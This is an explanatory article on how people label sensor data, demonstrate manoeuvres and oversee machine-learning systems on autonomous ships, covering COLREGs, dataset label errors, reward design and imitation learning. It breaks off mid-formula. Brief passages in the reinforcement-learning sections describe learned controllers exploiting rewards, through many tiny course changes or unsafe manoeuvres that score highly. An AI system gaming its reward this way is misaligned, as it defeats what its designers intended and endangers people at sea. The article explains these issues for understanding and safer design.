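# Human labelling, correction and oversight of machine learning in autonomous ships

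## What does an autonomous ship decide, and where do people come in?

An autonomous ship can carry out some or all of its navigation without a person giving each command. Regulators call it a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. The term covers ships ranging from a crewed freighter whose software suggests course changes to a ferry with nobody aboard. In each case, the software takes over part of the work of the officer on watch, who looks out for other traffic, judges whether a collision is possible, chooses a legal manoeuvre and carries it out.

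Engineers write some of this software by hand, as explicit rules and calculations. Other parts use machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples that people provide. People also test the finished system, watch it at work, take control when it goes wrong and are legally responsible for what the ship does. What each person can contribute depends on where they enter the chain of decisions.

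### From the sensors to an estimate of risk

Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour) in open water on a clear day. A cargo ship is 4.2 nautical miles away, 45 degrees to starboard (right) of dead ahead, and is heading west, also at 12 knots. If neither changes course or speed, they will collide in 15 minutes.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) divides the system that has to prevent this into three layers. The navigation layer gathers sensor data and builds a picture of the surroundings, the guidance layer plans routes and manoeuvres, and the control layer sends instructions to the rudder and engines. The sensors usually include radar, cameras, laser rangefinders and a receiver for AIS, the radio system by which ships broadcast their identity, position,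 course and speed. They overlap on purpose, because radar can miss small boats and floating objects, and AIS shows only ships that transmit.

Detection is the step that developers most often leave to machine learning. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes two common camera methods. One sorts the image into water and obstacles to map where the ship could go. The other locates vessels and other objects and assigns each to a category. Both learn from images that people have labelled, and the second can only choose among the categories in its training data.

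Next, tracking software combines successive radar and AIS readings into a track for each ship, which estimates where it is and how it is moving. Engineers usually program this step. Most research on collision avoidance starts from the finished tracks. *Autonomous Collision Avoidance at Sea* (Burmeister and Constapel, 2021) surveyed 48 publications from 2015 to 2020 and found that most of those that specified their sensors relied on AIS and radar; only two referred to cameras. All of them assumed that the object ahead was a ship with a known position and speed. So the programmed part of the system can use a mistaken output from the learned part as if it were correct.

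To assess the risk, the software calculates the closest point of approach, meaning how near the two ships will come, and when, if both hold their course and speed. Let **p** be the other ship's position and **v** its velocity, both relative to one's own ship. The time to the closest approach is t = −(**p** · **v**) / |**v**|², and the distance at that moment is |**p** + **v**t|. In the example, the other ship is 3 miles east and 3 miles north, and it closes at 12 knots along each axis. That gives t = 72/288 of an hour, or 15 minutes, and a distance of zero. Most of the methods in Burmeister and Constapel's survey use this calculation and start collision avoidance when the time and distance both fall below thresholds that somebody has to choose.

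### The collision rules

The COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, govern what the ship may do next. They date from 1972 and were written for human navigators, so some of the wording is hard to turn into code. NOAA, the US ocean agency, publishes the full text in its handbook *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*.

Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means", so a ship with cameras but no microphones would fall short. Under Rule 7, the navigator must assume there is a risk of collision if the compass bearing of an approaching ship does not appreciably change, or if there is any doubt. In the example, the bearing stays at 45 degrees until impact.

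Three rules then settle who has to move:

- Overtaking (Rule 13): a vessel that comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind its beam, the line straight out to the side, must keep clear until it is finally past.
- Head-on (Rule 14): two power-driven vessels that meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses both turn to starboard, so that each passes on the other's port (left-hand) side.
- Crossing (Rule 15): of two power-driven vessels, the one that has the other on its own starboard side keeps out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoids crossing ahead of the other.

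The northbound ship has the cargo ship to starboard, so it is the give-way vessel, and Rule 16 requires it to take early and substantial action. The cargo ship is the stand-on vessel. Under Rule 17 it must hold its course and speed, which makes it predictable. It may act once the give-way vessel is plainly not taking appropriate action, and it must act once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent the collision alone.

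Burmeister and Constapel divide these duties into four stages: both ships are free to move, then the give-way ship must act, then the stand-on ship may act, and finally it must. Most of the algorithms in their survey handle only the first two stages. The last two occur when something has already gone wrong, but they are harder to program because a ship's inertia matters more as time runs out.

Under Rule 8, a manoeuvre should be made in ample time, and navigators should avoid a string of small course changes. The manoeuvre should also be large enough for the other ship's crew to notice by eye or on radar, so it serves partly as a signal to them.

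Rule 2 qualifies all the other rules. In *COLREG* (2026), the current edition from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, it still has two parts. Following the rules does not excuse anyone who neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", or good seamanship, yet special circumstances may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Engineers can express a 22.5-degree sector in a line of code, but the ordinary practice of seamen exists mainly in what experienced people do, which is a large part of the case for learning from them.

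### Choosing the turn

Suppose the northbound ship turns 30 degrees to starboard at once and the cargo ship keeps its course and speed, as Rule 17 requires. Ignoring the time the turn takes, the ships miss each other by 1.1 nautical miles, and the northbound ship passes behind the cargo ship. If the northbound ship turns 30 degrees to port instead, the miss distance is the same, but it crosses ahead of the cargo ship. The rules, not the distance, give a reason to prefer one turn to the other.

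Engineers have several ways of building that preference in. Christensen and colleagues describe one representative method, scenario-based model predictive control. At each step, the software simulates a limited set of course and speed changes and scores each by adding together collision risk, penalties for breaking the COLREGs and the effort of the manoeuvre. It then chooses the option with the lowest score. In the crossing, it rejects the port turn because the penalty raises that turn's score.

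*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter scheme. The program rules out velocities that would lead to a collision, and the COLREGs fix the side on which the ship must pass. It then picks the remaining velocity closest to the one the ship would otherwise have kept, or orders a stop if there is none. The difference matters for Rule 2 because the first method can in principle depart from the ordinary rules in an emergency, when a high enough collision risk outweighs a penalty, whereas a fixed side leaves only slowing or stopping. Some of the paper's authors work for the American Bureau of Shipping, a classification society (a body that sets technical rules for ships and certifies that they are met). The tests so far are simulations.

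Both methods are programmed, as most still are. Burmeister and Constapel found few systems that learned to choose manoeuvres, although the number was growing. Patil and colleagues also note the recent interest in learned methods, but caution that these need a lot of training data and that it is difficult to see why a learned system acts as it does.

The last step is steering and engine control, which engineers normally program as well. Some methods in the survey pass a new course to the autopilot, while others command the rudder and engine directly. The sensors then pick up the result and the cycle starts again. This fits Rule 8, which requires the navigator to keep checking the manoeuvre until the other vessel is past and clear.

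### One crossing, four kinds of human input

A label is a human judgement attached to a piece of data. Someone looks at a recorded camera image of the crossing, draws a box around the cargo ship and types "ship". After training on many such images, the detector can find similar ships by itself, but the labels contain no information about what the autonomous ship should do next.

A demonstration is a recorded human manoeuvre that a system learns to imitate. For example, an experienced navigator in the same crossing, in a simulator or at sea, might turn 30 degrees to starboard with 12 minutes to spare. The recording contains both ships' positions and the navigator's commands. It shows when and how far the navigator turned, which the COLREGs leave open, but not the navigator's reasons or what would have happened after a worse choice.

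A preference ranks alternatives. For example, the software might offer a single 30-degree turn to starboard or three 10-degree turns spread over several minutes. Both options turn the ship in the lawful direction, but the first 10-degree turn alone would leave a gap of less than 0.4 miles, and the other ship's crew might not notice it. A navigator applying Rule 8 ranks the single turn higher. That ranking shows which option is better, but not by how much or whether a third would have been better than both.

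Judgements like these can also be used to test a model. Christensen and colleagues asked people which manoeuvres were acceptable in a set of harbour scenes and which was best, then compared the answers with a model's choices. The study did not train the model on either the labels ("acceptable") or the preferences ("best").

An override happens during operation, when a person takes control from the automation or cancels its action. For example, if the software begins the port turn across the cargo ship's bow, an operator can stop it and steer to starboard. On the boat that Christensen and colleagues tested, the operator's joystick took priority over the software so that the operator could do this. An override protects the ship immediately, but it improves the system only if somebody keeps the record, works out what went wrong and changes the software.

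### The people, and how closely they watch

The labeller and the demonstrating navigator do their work before the voyage, and the labeller may never have been to sea. The tester runs the system through encounters, mostly in simulation, and looks for failures. During the voyage, there may be a crew aboard who can keep watch and take the helm. There may also be a remote operator, who monitors or controls the ship from a remote operations centre. The centre is usually ashore, but Zhang and colleagues quote an IMO definition under which it can be another crewed vessel.

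An autonomous ship still has a master, who has legal command of the ship and responsibility for it. Under the MASS Code, which IMO adopted in May 2026, the master may work from a remote operations centre, as da Luz explains in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. A certifying surveyor, who works for the ship's flag state or for a classification society, judges whether the whole arrangement is fit to sail. This assessment goes beyond software to include the operations centre, the division of tasks, the people and the procedures, according to Shipping Australia's *Inside the MASS Code*.

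The people who influence how an autonomous ship behaves may not be the people responsible for it. A labeller who draws a box around the wrong object can affect every ship that runs the detector, and will probably never hear of it. The master is responsible for the ship but may have had no part in training the detector.

How much a remote operator can do about a bad decision depends on the level of oversight. Under direct control, the operator steers the ship in real time. Under continuous supervision, the software steers while the operator watches and decides whether to step in. An on-call operator waits for the system to signal that it needs help. Zhang and colleagues treat the last two as variants of remote supervision, but the difference between them matters in the crossing. An attentive supervisor can see the port turn begin and cancel it. The on-call operator hears nothing unless the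 software raises an alarm, and nothing would trigger an alarm if the software has wrongly scored the port turn as safe.

The best-known classification of autonomous ships does not draw this distinction. When IMO reviewed its treaties to see how they would apply to such ships, it defined four degrees of autonomy, which Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions*, set out as follows:

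1. Seafarers aboard operate the ship, with automated processes and decision support. Some operations may be automatic.
2. People control the ship from another location, and there are seafarers aboard.
3. People control the ship from another location, and there are no seafarers aboard.
4. The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The degrees specify where the people are and who or what makes the decisions, but not how closely anyone monitors the ship. Zhang and colleagues point out that staff ashore would normally still monitor a ship at the fourth degree, which is fully autonomous.

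Song and colleagues note that a ship's level of autonomy may change between phases of a voyage. The ship might need very little human intervention while crossing open water, but a great deal a few hours later as it approaches a busy port.

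## How do people teach a ship to recognise what its sensors see?

A kayak, a buoy or a yacht without an AIS transmitter may show up only on camera, which records just the colour and brightness of each pixel. People label the objects those pixels show, but they make most of their mistakes on small and distant craft.

### From video to training data

*LaRS* (Žust, Perš and Kristan, 2023) describes the whole process for a dataset meant for small uncrewed boats, with 4,006 labelled images from lakes, rivers and seas.

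The team first chose which video frames to label, because neighbouring frames are almost identical and labelling them all takes a lot of work and adds little. They searched the web for scenes that older datasets lacked, using phrases such as "polar kayaking" and "boat ride in the rain", and took 897 frames from 396 videos. They added 1,354 frames from their own recordings and 1,755 from existing datasets. They also ran an existing obstacle detector over the videos and picked out frames in which it had missed an obstacle or mistaken a reflection for one.

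The labelling scheme has a fixed list of eleven classes. Three cover the background: water, sky, and static obstacles such as shores and piers. Eight cover things that move or float: boats and ships, row boats, paddle boards, buoys, swimmers, animals, floats, and "other". A tanker and a motorboat get the same label, so training on these labels will not teach a model to tell them apart.

Labellers can draw a rectangle around each object, which is quick but includes some of the surrounding water, or assign every pixel to a class, which is slower but gives the object's outline. For LaRS, a professional labelling company marked pixels and used an "ignore" label for regions that nobody could outline reliably.

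The researchers checked the labels, which professionals had made, in two passes. They first trained several models on the labelled images and looked for large areas where model and label disagreed, which exposed errors in 210 images. They then inspected every label on a moving obstacle by eye and corrected about 3,600 more errors, nearly one per image.

Novices and experts shared the checking for *KOLOMVERSE* (2022), a Korean dataset of about 2.15 million images in five classes. Novices flagged anything that looked wrong, and experts then verified the reports and relabelled the objects. A second person helps partly because mistakes depend on who is labelling. *Smooth bounding box for object detection* (2026), a study of object detection in general, attributes errors in bounding boxes to tired annotators more than to particular images.

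Once people have labelled the images, a program uses them to train the model. The model predicts labels for an image, and the program measures how far the prediction is from the human label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap. After many repetitions, the researchers test the model on images it has not seen. Žust and colleagues kept 30% of LaRS for testing, and put all the frames from any one video on the same side of the split so that a model could not score well by remembering a particular harbour. They also withheld the test labels, so other teams have to submit predictions to a server. Failures in the test show which scenes people should collect, label or relabel before training the model again.

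### Why distant craft suffer most

To score a detector, researchers need a rule for when a predicted box matches a human-labelled one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Many tests count a detection as correct if its IoU with the label is at least 0.5. DNV's *AI on Watch*, for example, describes a 2025 student competition that used this threshold for its main score on images from a Norwegian passenger ship.

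The same labelling error lowers the intersection over union (IoU) more for a small box than for a large one. If a labeller draws a 20 by 20 pixel box 5 pixels too far to the left, the drawn and correct boxes share 15 × 20 = 300 pixels and together cover 400 + 400 − 300 = 500, so the IoU is 0.60. For a 200 by 200 box, the same error gives 39,000/41,000, or 0.95. In general, a sideways error of d pixels in a box w pixels wide gives an IoU of (w − d)/(w + d), which drops below 0.5 once the error exceeds a third of the width.

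Distance makes this a safety problem. The table assumes a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 65-degree view and a 6-metre boat lying side-on near the centre of the picture. The last column also assumes that the ship is travelling at 12 knots and the boat is not moving.

| Distance to the boat | Width in the image | IoU after a 5-pixel error | Time until the ship reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 metres | 200 pixels | 0.95 | 7 seconds |
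| 450 metres | 20 pixels | 0.60 | 73 seconds |
| 1 nautical mile | 5 pixels | 0 | 5 minutes |

Rule 8 requires a ship to act in ample time, so it has to detect a boat while the boat is still only a few pixels wide, when labels are least exact. A longer lens or a sharper sensor increases the distance at which a boat spans a given number of pixels, but it increases all such distances by the same proportion.

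The sizes in the table are typical of real data. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual competition. In its thermal camera images from German, British and Dutch waters, 63.4% of the labelled objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. The median navigational object, a class separate from vessels, measured 8.3 by 18.6 pixels, so misplacing the box by 3 pixels across its narrow side is enough to fail the 0.5 threshold. Every method in the competition found vessels more reliably than navigational objects.

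The same competition also used LaRS. The best available model scored 95.4 out of 100 on water, sky and static obstacles but only 43.0 on moving ones, on a measure of how well it finds, names and outlines each object. None of the 26 new entries beat its overall score of 57.3. That score is well above the 41.7 that Žust and colleagues reported as the best in 2023. Detection was worst for the smallest obstacles, which were also the most numerous.

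### What label errors do to a detector

An imprecise box teaches the model the wrong edges in training and can make a correct detection count as a mistake in testing. A missing box is worse because the training program treats anything unlabelled as background, so an unlabelled kayak is effectively used as an example of water.

The Singapore Maritime Dataset is the best-documented case of maritime labelling. Prasad, Rajan and colleagues (2016) published it in *Video Processing from Electro-optical Sensors for Object Detection and Tracking* with 192,980 object annotations, drawn as boxes by volunteers without special expertise. When Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) reviewed the labels for *Object Detection and Classification Based on YOLO-V5 with Improved Maritime Dataset*, they found that some boxes included a lot of sea, while others cut off part of the boat. Similar-looking boats were labelled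 "speed boat" in one place and "ferry" in another. The "other" class included a clearly recognisable person, although the dataset had a "swimming person" class, which was empty.

Kim and colleagues created SMD-Plus by tightening the boxes, labelling some missed kayaks and reducing the ten classes to seven. Their smallest detector's average precision rose from 0.772 to 0.898 at the 0.5 threshold. (Average precision combines the share of real objects that a detector finds with the share of its detections that are real; 1 is perfect.) When averaged over stricter thresholds as well, it rose from 0.386 to 0.522. These gains are hard to interpret because the researchers changed the training labels, the test labels and the choice of test videos. Some of the improvement must come from the detector learning better, and some from the changes to the test.

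The 2026 thermal competition gives somewhat clearer evidence. A team from HD Korea Shipbuilding noticed that the organisers had labelled wind turbines inconsistently. Correcting those labels added 0.027 to the team's average precision, the largest gain any team reported from a single technique. The team finished third, 0.018 behind the winner, which combined six models and took two to three minutes per image. Spending an afternoon or two correcting labels may be a better use of time than adding another model, at least when there are only 704 training images to check.

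The best measurements of missing labels come from land. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four standard sets of street and everyday scenes, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. Their labels for COCO, one of the most widely used sets, contain 40% more objects than the original labels. Wrong classes were rare, and missing boxes were the most common error in all four sets. Most of the missing objects were small. COCO's labels missed 16,219 objects, but only 2,685 of these were at least 40 pixels high and had a fairly certain class. Part of the gap reflects different conventions, such as whether to box a crowd as one object or many. The corrections changed the detectors' scores but left their ranking mostly intact, so flawed labels may still be good enough for choosing the better of two detectors, though they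 give a poor estimate of how many boats it will miss.

Vessel datasets seem to have incomplete labels. Researchers assembling *VesselBench-800K* (2026), a collection of overhead images, had to revise existing labels because they left out small or tightly packed vessels. Tiny vessels, wakes and cluttered coastlines caused most of the ambiguity.

Cleaning a dataset can also hide the problem. ABOships is a set of 9,880 images taken from a waterbus in Finland. *A Benchmark for Maritime Object Detection with Centernet on an Improved Dataset* (2023) removed the labels of very small objects, since the original had 8,740 labels covering less than 16 by 16 pixels, and merged the classes into four. The best detector then reached a mean average precision of 74.4%. With the camera in the table above, a 6-metre motorboat falls below that size at about 570 metres. The boats that lost their labels are still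 in the pictures but now count as background, so the score doesn't measure whether a detector would find them.

### Sharing the work with a model

People cannot label everything a ship's cameras record, and the most knowledgeable people have other work to do. Goupilleau, Ceillier and Corbineau (2021) make this point in *Active learning for object detection in high-resolution satellite images* about the military experts who label aircraft. It presumably applies to experienced navigators too.

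In active learning, the model selects the images that people label. *Active Learning for Deep Detection Neural Networks* (2019) describes the cycle. Researchers train a detector on a small labelled set and run it on a large unlabelled one. A program scores each image by how much the detector would probably learn from it, for instance because its predictions for that image are uncertain. People label the highest-scoring images, the researchers retrain the detector, and they repeat the cycle until the labelling budget runs out. *Ship Detection in SAR Images with Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) applies this method to ships in satellite radar images, and people correct the model's detections in each round.

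Ranking images by the model's uncertainty saves labelling work by skipping those that would add little to its training, such as another clear view of a container ship. But the ranking can miss objects that the model misclassifies with high confidence. If the model confidently classifies a low grey hull as a wave, for example, the image is ranked last for labelling. The LaRS team partly avoided this problem by having people review the detector's output and select its failures.

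In automatic labelling, the model proposes a label and a person accepts or corrects it. *A survey of image labelling for computer vision applications* (2021) cites studies in other fields where this cut labelling time significantly. The method suits video. For *MVTD* (2025), a maritime tracking dataset, people drew a precise box in the first frame of each sequence and software produced rough boxes for the rest. Reviewers sent bad boxes back for revision, and the team averaged the corrected versions.

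People judge less independently when they check a proposal than when they label from scratch. Penquitt and colleagues gave annotators some objects with a suggested class and some without. For certain kinds of object, people chose the suggested class more often when they could see it, but in one set of street scenes the effect was weak or absent. The difference seems to depend on how ambiguous the object is, so suggestions may have more influence on how people label a blurred shape near the horizon. A missed object is even harder to catch, because there is no proposal to reject and the checker has to search the whole image.

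AIS offers another source of labels, because a transmission gives a ship's type, size and position. *Real-time Ship Recognition and Georeferencing for the Improvement of Maritime Situational Awareness* (2024) describes a dataset from a German port that used AIS to identify the ships in each picture, with messages and images no more than 100 milliseconds apart. Satellite images are harder to match. For *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations* (2026), researchers sampled 3,250 vessels from satellite radar images with matching AIS records. They inspected candidates by hand for ships that were not where AIS reported them, missing AIS information, and hulls whose length in the image did not fit the reported length. They accepted a smaller dataset to get more reliable labels.

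AIS matching cannot label a vessel that does not transmit. *xView3-SAR* (2022), a dataset for finding fishing vessels that do not broadcast their position, therefore combined AIS data with labels from professionals who inspected 437 radar images by eye. An autonomous ship's detector also needs human labels, because the ship depends most on its cameras to detect the boats that AIS cannot label.

Some developers drop the human check altogether. The winners of the 2026 thermal competition had their models label the competition's 381 unlabelled test images and trained on the roughly 794 resulting boxes. A further round of training, in which one version of a model labelled images for another, raised their best single detector's score from 0.456 to 0.472 on separate validation images. A ship cannot train in advance on the scenes it will meet, so the winning score probably overstates slightly how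 well the method would work at sea.

### What the labels leave out

A dataset without errors can still lack important scenes. Žust and colleagues trained one model on different older datasets and tested each version on LaRS. The version trained on 1,325 images from the sea alone found 69.9% of the moving obstacles, compared with 80.4% after training on LaRS. But only 28.2% of its detections were real, compared with 67.6% after training on LaRS, and a boat using it would repeatedly stop for reflections. Combining two older sets, one of them from rivers, raised the share of real detections to 55.0%. The combined set was only about a fifth smaller than the LaRS training set, so variety seems to matter more here than the number of images.

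Developers collect data locally partly to prepare systems for new waters. Before the Japanese containership Suzaku's trial voyage, Orca AI trained the recognition system on a year of data from the ship, according to MarineLink's *Autonomous Containership Trialed in Japan* (2022).

In the LaRS tests, models did worst at night, in strong reflections, in rain, through dirty lenses, and among plants and debris. They coped fairly well with sun glitter and fog. The fog result needs care, because labellers can mark only what they can see. If fog hides a boat completely, the boat gets no label and the model loses no points for missing it. A good score in fog therefore means that a model detects roughly what a person can see in the same picture. Radar or AIS could reveal the hidden boats if someone matches their data to the images. *NavEYE* (2026), which presents a system that combines these sensors,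 matched the data by comparing positions and movements and then reviewed every match by hand.

Recognising obstacles at night remains hard even with additional types of sensor. Another of the 2026 challenges supplied ordinary camera images, thermal images and laser measurements together, and scored entries by intersection over union (IoU), a measure of the overlap between predicted and labelled obstacle pixels. For moving obstacles, the winner's IoU fell from 78.8% by day to 35.4% at night, and the runner-up's fell from 70.3% to 7.4%.

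Some objects are rare in the training data. The original Singapore labels include 117,436 objects in the class "vessel/ship" but only 3,065 buoys. Even a large set of labels can cover few distinct objects, because every frame of each video is labelled and thousands of boxes may show the same few boats. SMD-Plus has 3,798 kayak labels, yet the smallest detector's average precision for kayaks was 0.006. It rose to 0.16, which is still very poor, after Kim and colleagues pasted copies of rare objects into other training images.

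Newer methods generate whole images. *Quality-Driven and Diversity-Aware Sample Expansion for Robust Marine Obstacle Segmentation* (2025) describes one that varies the style of a scene while preserving its labelled layout. This can help with unfamiliar light or weather, but the obstacles are still the ones that people labelled in the original images.

The class list itself leaves things out. BSH's *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance*, from the German maritime agency, compared the lists in use with the vessel types in the COLREGs. The lists split power-driven vessels into ferries, cargo ships, speedboats and so on, though the rules treat these alike. Yet BSH's field study could not show that any system recognised a "vessel restricted in her ability to manoeuvre", such as a dredger at work. An ordinary power-driven ship must keep clear of such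 a vessel under Rule 18, whichever side it is on. If the label says only "ship", the software may apply the crossing rule and hold its course when it should give way. (Hazards that fit no class at all, such as a drifting container, need tests of their own.)

*Assuring Safe Implementation of Decision Support Functionality based on Data-driven Methods* concludes that the dataset needs testing and verification as well as the model. Engineers normally test a system against a specification, but nobody can write rules for what every boat looks like in every light. The training images have to take the place of those rules, so an assessor should check that the images cover the situations the ship will meet. Counting images by class, size, weather and location is easier than judging their labels. Swansea University's *Geospatial machine learning in safety critical systems*, a project with the UK Hydrographic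 Office, still lists as a research question how to measure disagreement between labellers and how far to trust the result. Deciding which situations to check for also takes knowledge of the sea that a labeller may not have.

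## How do navigators teach a ship which manoeuvre to make?

Even with perfect labels, the software on the northbound ship in the earlier crossing would have to decide when and how far to turn. Navigators can teach the software this judgement by demonstrating manoeuvres or by comparing them. Engineers can also train it without navigators by defining what makes a manoeuvre good and letting the software find one by trial and error.

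### Rewards that engineers write

In reinforcement learning, the software practises in a simulator and receives a number, the reward, after each action. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, to collect more reward. Lesy, Mercelis and Anwar (2025), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vessel Navigation*, define the best policy as

π* = argmax E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

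Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action, r is the reward, and E is the average over the ways the encounter might unfold. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The reward, r, encodes all the seamanship. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) adds up seven terms, which cover progress towards the goal, reaching it, control effort, heading, speed, protected zones and breaches of the COLREGs. Somebody has to decide how much each term counts. The penalty for a collision is 1 point in *IoT-Enabled Autonomous Maritime Navigation in Smart Ports* (2026), 50 in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) and 10,000 in *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

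Each system uses its own scale for the other terms, so these penalties can be compared only as ratios to those terms. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for a minute's delay and 50 for a collision. The software will then accept an extra 1% risk of collision to save one minute, because that risk adds only half a point. Most navigators would find this absurd. If the penalty for a collision is 10,000 points, the software will accept a delay of up to 100 minutes to avoid the same risk.

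Engineers also have to anticipate odd behaviour that scores well. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) includes a "comfort" term that penalises steering when there is little risk of collision, because the ship might otherwise make many tiny course changes that no human would make. Good results in practice encounters also may not carry over to harder ones. The ship in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) behaved correctly in all 100 runs of each of three simple encounters, but the researchers caution that this does not guarantee the same in more complex traffic.

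### Copying recorded actions

Imitation learning replaces the reward with demonstrations. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, each recorded moment is a pair: the situation s and the action a that the navigator took. Training looks for the policy π that minimises

Σ (π(s) − a)²

over all the pairs. If the navigator turned 30 degrees and the model proposes 24, that pair adds 36 to the total. Nobody has to explain why 30 degrees was right.

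Pham, Brahmanage and Kumar (2025), in *ShipNaviSim*, tried this on AIS records from the Singapore Strait. They chose an area of about 7 by 8 kilometres where ships cut across the traffic lanes, and used 8,437 tracks for training and 2,948 later ones for testing. At each ten-second step, the model receives the recent movements of its own ship and the ten nearest others, plus the destination, and outputs a change in position and heading. The researchers kept only tankers and cargo ships in the data, so the model presumably learned nothing about keeping clear of tugs and fishing boats.

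All the tests were simulations in which the model steered one ship while the others replayed their recorded tracks. It came within 200 metres of the recorded end point in 76.8% of the test runs. It spent 20.6% of the time within 555 metres of another vessel, the researchers' definition of a near miss, compared with 15.4% for the human crews. When they retrained the model without information about nearby ships, its success rate on the training tracks fell from 80.8% to 9.3%, so the original model was using information about other traffic and not just memorising popular routes.

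Two of the comparison methods show why no single score is enough. Inverse soft Q-learning had about as few near misses as the cloned model, but in the worst case its ships moved at an average of 57 degrees to the direction they were pointing. Autobot, a trajectory predictor, had slightly fewer near misses than the human crews, mainly because it steered out of the area early, before meeting much traffic.

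Replayed ships cannot react when the model does something unexpected, which makes the test easier in some encounters and harder in others. Pham and colleagues therefore let the model control half the surrounding ships as well. The share of test runs in which the original ship reached its goal fell to 69.6%.

### How small errors compound

Competent navigators correct small deviations early, so their records contain few large ones. If a cloned policy turns slightly too little, the ship ends up a little off any demonstrated track. The policy was trained on fewer examples of similar situations, so its next action is less reliable, and the resulting error takes the ship further from the situations in the records.

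A model that makes a decision every ten seconds makes 90 decisions in a 15-minute encounter. If it makes a mistake in 1% of familiar situations, and mistakes have no effect on later decisions, it will make 0.9 mistakes on average. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the ship outside the demonstrations and every later decision is also wrong. The expected number of mistakes is then the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ for t from 1 to 90, which is about 31. A real model should fall somewhere in between, depending on how well it recovers.

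A technical report from Mitsubishi Electric concludes that developers who train a system to copy actions directly need demonstrations that include errors and how to correct them. Making errors deliberately on a real tanker is dangerous, but captains can demonstrate recoveries in a simulator. Overrides also provide demonstrations, since a person who takes control shows what to do in a situation that the system itself created.

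Some cloned policies perform well despite compounding error. Lesy and colleagues trained one on 500,000 recorded steps in a simulator of inland shipping. When they changed the conditions, it performed about as well as a policy trained by reinforcement learning. However, the "expert" it copied was another trained program, whose examples were probably more consistent than those of thousands of different crews.

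### Inferring the goal behind a manoeuvre

Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to infer the navigator's goal from demonstrated manoeuvres. It searches for a reward function under which those manoeuvres would have been good choices. The ship could then use this function to choose manoeuvres in unfamiliar situations.

*Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2024) sets out the original version. Engineers list features **φ** of a situation, such as the distance to the nearest ship or the delay so far, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r(s) = **w** · **φ**(s), with unknown weights **w**. For any policy, **μ** is the average discounted total of each feature, E[Σ γᵗ **φ**(sₜ)], so the expected total reward is **w** · **μ**. A policy with the same **μ** as the navigator's therefore does as well as the navigator whatever the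 true weights are, as long as the list of features is complete.

Many different rewards fit the same demonstrations. Even a reward of zero everywhere does, because it makes all manoeuvres equally good. The maximum-entropy method deals with this by assuming that navigators choose better routes more often, but not always:

P(route) ∝ exp(R(route))

where R is the total reward. A route that scores one point more than another is e, or about 2.7, times as likely. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded routes as probable as possible.

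In *Investigation and Imitation of Human Captains' Maneuver Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Higaki, Hashimoto and Yoshioka (2022) first checked that inverse reinforcement learning could recover a suitable reward from example routes. They then asked experienced captains to steer through congested water in a simulator, estimated the reward from the captains' tracks and searched for the route that maximised it. The resulting route avoided several ships and complied with the COLREGs.

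Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Informed Imitation Learning for Autonomous Ships*, designed a series of harder encounters involving multiple ships. They recorded human experts handling these in a simulator and trained a reward model that accounts for the physics of ship movement. The software then learned a policy from that reward. They report that in simulated tests it manoeuvred safely and efficiently, much as the experts did, and avoided the problems of hand-written rewards. They also claim that the learned reward "inherently" ensures compliance with the COLREGs, which seems too strong. Even if the reward favours compliance, a policy can fail to learn it or find other behaviour that gets a higher reward.

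That second failure is a general problem. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), a study of Arctic shipping, points out that a learned reward can predict experts' actions accurately and still be unsafe to optimise. The demonstrations test the reward only on what experts did. If the reward is mistakenly high for some manoeuvre that no captain would try, a program searching for the highest reward may well choose it.

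One way to reduce this risk is to penalise unusual behaviour directly. Park, Cap and colleagues (2021), in *Social Trajectory Planning for Urban Autonomous Surface Vessels*, did so for robotic boats in Amsterdam, where boats generally keep right but their distance from the bank varies from place to place. Their planner minimises

λT + Σ −ln p(v | x)

where T is the travel time and p(v | x) is how common velocity v is among human-operated boats at position x. Rare movements cost more, and nobody has to list the features that make a route acceptable. In tests with AIS data, these routes led to fewer head-on encounters than either the fastest routes or those from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The engineers still had to choose λ, which sets how much human-like behaviour the boat will give up to save time, and they left the actual avoidance of other boats to a separate planner.

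### Generating a whole route

Behaviour cloning can also fail when good navigators choose different manoeuvres. Suppose that, with 12 minutes left in the crossing, half of them turn 30 degrees to starboard and the other half hold their course, intending to turn later. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, a 15-degree turn that none of them made and that the other ship's crew might not notice.

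A diffusion policy can reproduce either choice without blending them. During training, a program takes a recorded route τ and adds random noise ε in growing amounts:

τₖ = √aₖ τ + √(1 − aₖ) ε

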